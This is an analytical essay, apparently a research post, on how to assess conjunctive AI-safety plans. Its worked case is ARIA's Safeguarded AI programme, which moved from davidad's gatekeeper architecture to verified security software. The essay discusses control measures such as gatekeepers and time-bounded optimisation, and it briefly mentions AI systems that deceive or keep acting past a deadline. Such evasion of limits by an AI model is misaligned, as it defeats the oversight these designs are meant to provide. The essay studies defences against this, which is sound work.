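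Suppose each of the four parts has a 60% chance of success, and there is only a 30% chance that they will fit together if nobody is responsible for integration. The plan then succeeds 3.9% of the time. If the team moves some people to integration, each part's chance might fall to 57% while the chance that the parts fit together rises to 80%. The plan would then succeed 8.4% of the time, more than twice as often, though the team would have fewer results to publish.

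### The exchange over ARC's ambition

One commenter on ARC's 2024 research overview asked for something close to a modular rebuild of the agenda. The commenter thought heuristic explanations were useful to study but saw little evidence that they belonged at the root of ARC's diagram. The commenter pointed out that Stephen Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with his ideas about cellular automata (simple rule-based computer models) at the root and all of physics branching from them.

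The commenter also worried that building so much on one undefended assumption made ARC's work hard to combine with other interpretability research. They wanted a less ambitious, more collaborative version that would improve and test the assumptions people make when they analyse a network statistically. This might also produce new tools for interpretability or anomaly detection as a side effect. The commenter suggested that ARC could start by asking, for example, what independence assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur in a network that recognises or generates images.

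Jacob Hilton, who wrote the overview, called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that his reply didn't fully answer it. He set out a range of positions from broad to specific. He was comfortable defending the broadest, but thought the most specific was probably too narrow and that ARC had focused on it too much. ARC's research was already moving in the broader direction.

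But he didn't give up the ambition. He thought ARC had to balance persuading sceptics with acting on its own convictions, and that both had been important in the history of science. He also defended looking for a mathematical theory, partly by arguing that mechanistic interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks.

The commenter considered that test too demanding, since by the same standard Darwin would have got no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. They thought mathematicians usually succeed by working outwards from simple examples and changing the question when it doesn't fit. But they conceded that some, such as Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman, had succeeded by attacking one hard problem directly, so ARC's bet wasn't necessarily a bad one. The two sides weren't far apart by the end, since ARC was already working on toy systems to learn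 from putting its ideas into practice.

They disagreed mainly about what a smaller agenda would lose. If heuristic explanations are one useful tool among many, ARC gains a lot from collaborators and gives up little. But if everything above them in the diagram depends on them, adapting to other people's methods takes time away from the most important work. ARC's later focus on beating sampling was a third option, since it gave outsiders something to test and kept the ambitious goal.

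### Deciding how far to split

A small trial can give a team most of the evidence it needs. The team picks the part with the fewest connections to the others, prepares it for an outside user, and records how many hours this takes. It uses the hours to estimate how far the part's chance of success has fallen, then compares the fall with the break-even figure. If full success is worth 200 times as much as the part alone, as in the example with V at 1,000, a fall from 60% to below 59% is too much.

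The team should also record every change to one part that forces a change in another. If the same two parts keep appearing together, the boundary between them is probably in the wrong place and the team should merge them. In the simulation, having three groups instead of five did no measurable damage, so an unsure team can start with a few large parts and divide them later.

Before splitting the plan further, the team needs to name the person who will combine the parts, give that person staff, and set a date for the first attempt. If it can't spare anyone for this, it shouldn't split the plan further. If an outside user would rely on one part for assurance that the whole system isn't deceptive, the team should not release that part until it can show how the parts behave together.

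## A worked case: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Safeguarded AI programme grew out of an openly conjunctive plan. Its funder, ARIA, divided the work into three areas and said that success in any one of them would be valuable. It later cancelled one of the areas, which gives a rare chance to compare that claim with what happened after the cancellation.

### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple (davidad) published the original plan in December 2022. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he asked how to build an AI system that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period", roughly the years in which uncontrolled AI could cause a global catastrophe, without creating worse dangers itself. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* breaks his answer into four steps:

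1. Understand the problem. AI systems close to human level turn scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world, which human experts check line by line. Other AI systems help people to state, in the same formal language, which outcomes they want to avoid.
2. Devise a plan. Developers train an AI system inside this model, and software tries to prove limits on how likely its strategy is to cause those outcomes.
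3. Examine the solution. Researchers test the trained system with other safety methods, such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).
4. Carry out the plan. The system makes high-level decisions for a limited period, perhaps a week, and gives detailed tasks to narrow AI systems that may run for only a minute.

The plan depends on four hypotheses. The first, scientific sufficiency, is that people can build a world model that human experts fully understand and that is accurate enough for this purpose. The model would not have to cover all of science. It could leave out everything below the level of quantum chemistry, for example, because a cautious AI system would avoid risky physics experiments. Davidad thinks the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The sceptical commenter who wanted early prototypes found that estimate very implausible.

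Deontic sufficiency is the hypothesis that a manageable list of formal conditions can make catastrophe unlikely, even if the list captures only a small part of what people value. Someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Similarly, *Safety First* argues that safety only requires preventing actively harmful outcomes, which is hopefully easier than full alignment. One idea was to forbid an AI from crossing boundaries such as the one around a person's body. This would rule out violence and pandemics, but it wouldn't make the AI cure cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

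The model-checking hypothesis is that software can prove useful limits on the trained system's behaviour in the world model. AI can speed up the search for a proof, but a trusted program checks whether each proof is valid, so a bad suggestion from the AI only wastes time. According to the explainer, the best methods could verify networks of about 100 neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but for AI systems that act step by step, these methods worked only in simple environments. In davidad's wording, the hypothesis also requires the method to arrive soon enough, and be attractive enough, for a coalition of developers to switch to it.

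The last hypothesis, time-bounded optimisation, is that training can produce systems that do their job well by a deadline and then stop, without making their choices permanent. For example, the reward could turn negative if a system kept going after its time ran out. This was a hypothesis davidad felt "pretty confident" about.

He thought the plan would work if all four hypotheses were true. If any was false, he expected people to find out before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Even a harmless failure can leave nothing useful behind, though. His expectation is also more convincing for some hypotheses than for others. People will notice if the software can't find a proof, but they may not notice if the world model leaves out a route to disaster, because the software may still produce a proof that is valid for the model.

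The hypotheses also trade off against each other. Adding detail makes the world model more likely to be accurate enough, but gives the checker more to check. An assessor who estimates the chance of each hypothesis separately might assume a detailed model for one and a simple model for the other, and so overestimate the chance that both hold.

The explainer criticised the plan for having many components that must all align. It listed several conditions outside the research, including an agreement by the major AI companies to stop building larger models for at least a year. It also expressed hope that work on world models and human wishes would help other research agendas, but didn't say which ones or who would use the work.

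### Three areas and what each needed

The £59 million programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. It divided the work into three areas, each answering an objection.

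| Area | Objection | What the area needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | Requirements from the applications teams |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a specification wouldn't be competitive | A modelling language and proof checker, plus test problems from the applications teams |
| Applications | Nobody would use such AI even if it existed | The tools, and AI systems that could pass the checks |

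ARIA wrote that success in any one of the three areas would be enough to make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would also show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

The last column of the table weakens the first claim. The applications area would succeed if an organisation used a gatekeeper in its real operations, but that requires a model to check against and an AI system that passes the check. Suppose each area has a 60% chance of success. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If machine learning can succeed only after the tools do, and applications only after both, that chance falls to 60%, which is the chance that the tools succeed. The chance that all three succeed is 22% in either case, provided that the 60% for each later area assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

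The programme's parts were less tightly linked than this. Under the 2024 thesis, applications teams would start by drafting models by hand, before the programme's own tools were ready. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of the nine teams planned to check AI for business processes with PRISM, an existing verification toolset. So existing software could replace part of the tools area for at least some problems.

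Parts of the tools area also depended on each other. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which together were meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, safety specifications and proofs. The work was easy to divide, and each project could publish its own papers, but the teams writing the software needed one coherent definition. Much of the work's value to the programme therefore depended on somebody combining the results.

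Success in the machine-learning area alone might have done harm. ARIA warned that a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would also help people who wrote bad ones. It planned to keep this research in one secure organisation and to fund separate work on how the public could agree on acceptable risks. By contrast, the tools would be open source, so outsiders could use them even if the rest of the programme ended.

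Beyond its three areas, the programme depended on rival developers and governments agreeing to use powerful AI only in safeguarded form. To give them a reason to agree, it aimed to persuade scientists that safeguarded AI could make the world safe within 15 years and earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn along the way. ARIA guessed that people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. It planned workshops and exchanges with other countries, but no research team could secure the agreement itself.

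### From gatekeepers to secure software

In 2025, ARIA offered £18 million, about 31% of the programme's £59 million, for one organisation to carry out all the machine-learning research. Applications were due by 1 October.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, davidad said he had come to think ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools area and widened that area's scope from controlling physical systems to tasks such as verifying software and hardware.

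A few months later, ARIA dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish. It had wanted to show companies a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA said that rapid progress had proved the assumption false. Nothing the applications teams achieved could have made the assumption true. Around the same time, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from davidad as director, and he became an adviser.

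In May 2026, ARIA published a new thesis in which it judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. It chose to work on societal resilience instead, using AI to build software and infrastructure that are much harder to attack or break. The programme now has two areas, tools and applications. "Technical Area 2" now refers to applications, but in older documents it refers to machine learning.

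Secure software needs much less than the 2022 plan did.

| Hypothesis in the 2022 plan | What a verified security component needs |
|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | An accurate model of the code, the hardware and the messages an attacker could send |
| Deontic sufficiency | A correct security rule, such as "only authorised devices can connect" |
| Model-checking feasibility | A proof that the code follows the rule |
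| Time-bounded optimisation | Nothing equivalent |

The new goal is also narrower than "cybersecurity" suggests. ARIA excludes attacks that rely on deceived staff, badly configured systems or a compromised supplier. It estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of that cost.

ARIA had only partly prepared this fallback. The 2024 thesis named more than a dozen possible applications, from power grids to aircraft, but not cybersecurity, and it didn't say when the programme should switch to a smaller goal. But the 2023 explainer had already suggested producing more formally verified software as a natural intermediate step. The new goal wasn't invented to disguise a failure, though nobody had committed in advance to being judged by it.

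### A part that became unnecessary

The tools area continued after ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, but this doesn't show that the programme was modular. ARIA made the decision before the main research began because it expected others to supply the same thing, not because of a technical failure. The tools still depend on capable AI, now supplied by frontier companies, to write models and search for proofs. If AI had turned out to be bad at this work, the tools would have lost their main intended user, and we don't know how useful they would still have been.

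There is some evidence that off-the-shelf language models can do part of the job. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for which such models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified code.

This is much better evidence for software than for power grids. The machine-learning area also aimed to help experts model complicated physical systems and to train controllers with proven safety limits. A model that can write verified code may still be bad at both. ARIA dropped the second round of physical applications, which was its main planned opportunity to test this, although the tools teams are still working on ways to certify neural controllers.

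If outsiders can supply the machine learning, the original goal should have become more likely. In the earlier example, the chance that all three areas succeed would rise from 22% to 36%. Yet ARIA became more pessimistic about the goal, probably because rapid progress made the machine-learning area unnecessary but also left less time for an international agreement.

Rapid progress is therefore an unusual common cause, because it helps one requirement and hurts another. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is slow, there is a 40% chance of getting the necessary AI capabilities in time and a 30% chance of an agreement. If progress is fast, the chances are 95% and 5%. On average, the capabilities have a 67.5% chance and the agreement a 17.5% chance, and multiplying these gives 11.8%. But the chance of getting both is 12% if progress is slow and 4.75% if it is fast,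 which averages 8.4%. The common cause makes full success less likely than multiplication suggests, whereas in the four-part example it made full success more likely.

ARIA's reason for cancelling the machine-learning area could also apply to the tools. If frontier models can already produce proofs in Lean or Dafny, someone else might build the other tools AI agents need. ARIA replies that existing proof software was designed for people, and that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel need to store, combine and check proofs differently. It also wants a common language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and uncertainty that can't be quantified.

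The second argument is stronger. AI companies have good reasons to improve tools for verifying ordinary software, but fewer to develop a mathematical language for power grids and epidemics, so ARIA's tools are hardest to replace in the physical applications it has postponed. ARIA plans to return to these applications as the tools mature, and is considering another funding call in 2027.

Some people might count one expected benefit as a harm. In the November interview, davidad said that frontier AI companies were eager for new tasks to train their models on and could use ARIA's open-source tools to improve formal reasoning. He called this a win-win, because better reasoning would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary set of tests. From the standpoint of Takeover Avoidance, however, this training also makes frontier models more capable, which is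 a harm even if no one ever builds a gatekeeper.

### Results so far

The best evidence that verified software is useful on its own comes from an earlier American programme, HACMS. Its researchers formally verified components of real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood skilled attackers' attempts to break in. This work was valuable without a gatekeeper or an international agreement. But HACMS provides little evidence about what ARIA's programme has added.

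ARIA's applications teams have mostly produced groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. According to ARIA, the team is now working with industrial partners. The groundwork is useful market research and could lead to a product, but ARIA hasn't yet reported a safeguarded system in everyday use.

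In December 2023, researchers at the programme's first workshop asked whether separate safety proofs for a system's components could be combined into a proof for the whole. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, whom the programme funds, released a theoretical paper on this question for Lyapunov functions, which are mathematical certificates that a system stays stable. The paper will count as a partial success if other people use its method to certify real systems.

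The cybersecurity work has barely begun. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software and one "red team" to attack it. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, but in mid-November ARIA was still accepting further proposals and said it would announce the successful applicants in the coming months. The projects end in November 2027, so a team that started on time could complete at most eight of the eight-week cycles, and one that starts in January 2027 could complete only five.

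The call's design does encourage partial success. ARIA likes projects with a "tractability ladder", in which early results are useful alone and also prepare the team for harder ones. In one of its examples, a team first verifies the parts of an SSH server (software for logging in to a computer remotely) that read incoming messages and check who is connecting. If this goes well, the team adds more functions and eventually builds a complete replacement server. On its own, though, the first stage is useful only if somebody puts the verified parts into a server that people already run.

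### What to look for by the end of 2027

By the time the programme ends, an assessor should be able to check five claims separately.

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody needs the components | A named organisation runs one in a live system and pays to maintain it | Downloads, pilots or letters of support |
| The components are more secure | The red team breaks comparable ordinary software much more often in the same time | A clean report with nothing to compare it with |
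| AI made verification practical | Much more verified code per person than in earlier projects of similar difficulty | A high benchmark score |
| ARIA's tools mattered | Teams finish proofs with them that they couldn't finish with existing software | Teams succeed using only Lean or Dafny |
| Some of the original goal survives | An AI controller with proven safety limits outperforms the existing one in a physical system | A mathematical model of such a system |

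The first claim matters most, and ARIA calls adoption "the programme's ultimate test of success". A good example of adoption would be an infrastructure operator replacing its remote-access software with a verified version.

To test the second claim, the red team can watch the blue teams work for six weeks but has only one week to attack each system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a component has a serious flaw, and the red team would find such a flaw within the week 60% of the time. If no attack succeeds, there is still a 29% chance that the component has the flaw. Blue teams choose a new target for each cycle, so some components may never face a second attack. ARIA could reduce this uncertainty by having the red team return to finished components and giving it ordinary software to attack for comparison.

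The verification of the seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, provides a rough baseline for the third claim. It took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or around 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a blue team of four people working for 15 months (five person-years) would verify about 1,700 lines. If the team verified 20,000 lines, AI would be the likely explanation, provided the code was as difficult as seL4's and the proven properties as strong. An assessor would have to check both conditions, and outsiders will be able to do so because ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

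The fourth claim is the easiest to overlook. ARIA doesn't require the blue teams to use the programme's own toolkit, so they might build excellent security software using only existing languages and frontier models. The applications would then be a partial success, but the area that survived the cancellation and received its £18 million would not. An assessor can check for this by asking each team which tools it used and what it would have done without them.

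Evidence for the fifth claim may not arrive by the end of 2027, because the programme has postponed most of its work on physical systems. A verified firewall would make a power station harder to attack, but it wouldn't show whether an AI system could safely run the grid. Securing the computers that run AI models is closer to the original purpose, because it could stop someone stealing a dangerous model. ARIA lists this among its preferred targets, so the programme could still reduce a risk from advanced AI if a frontier developer adopted the result.
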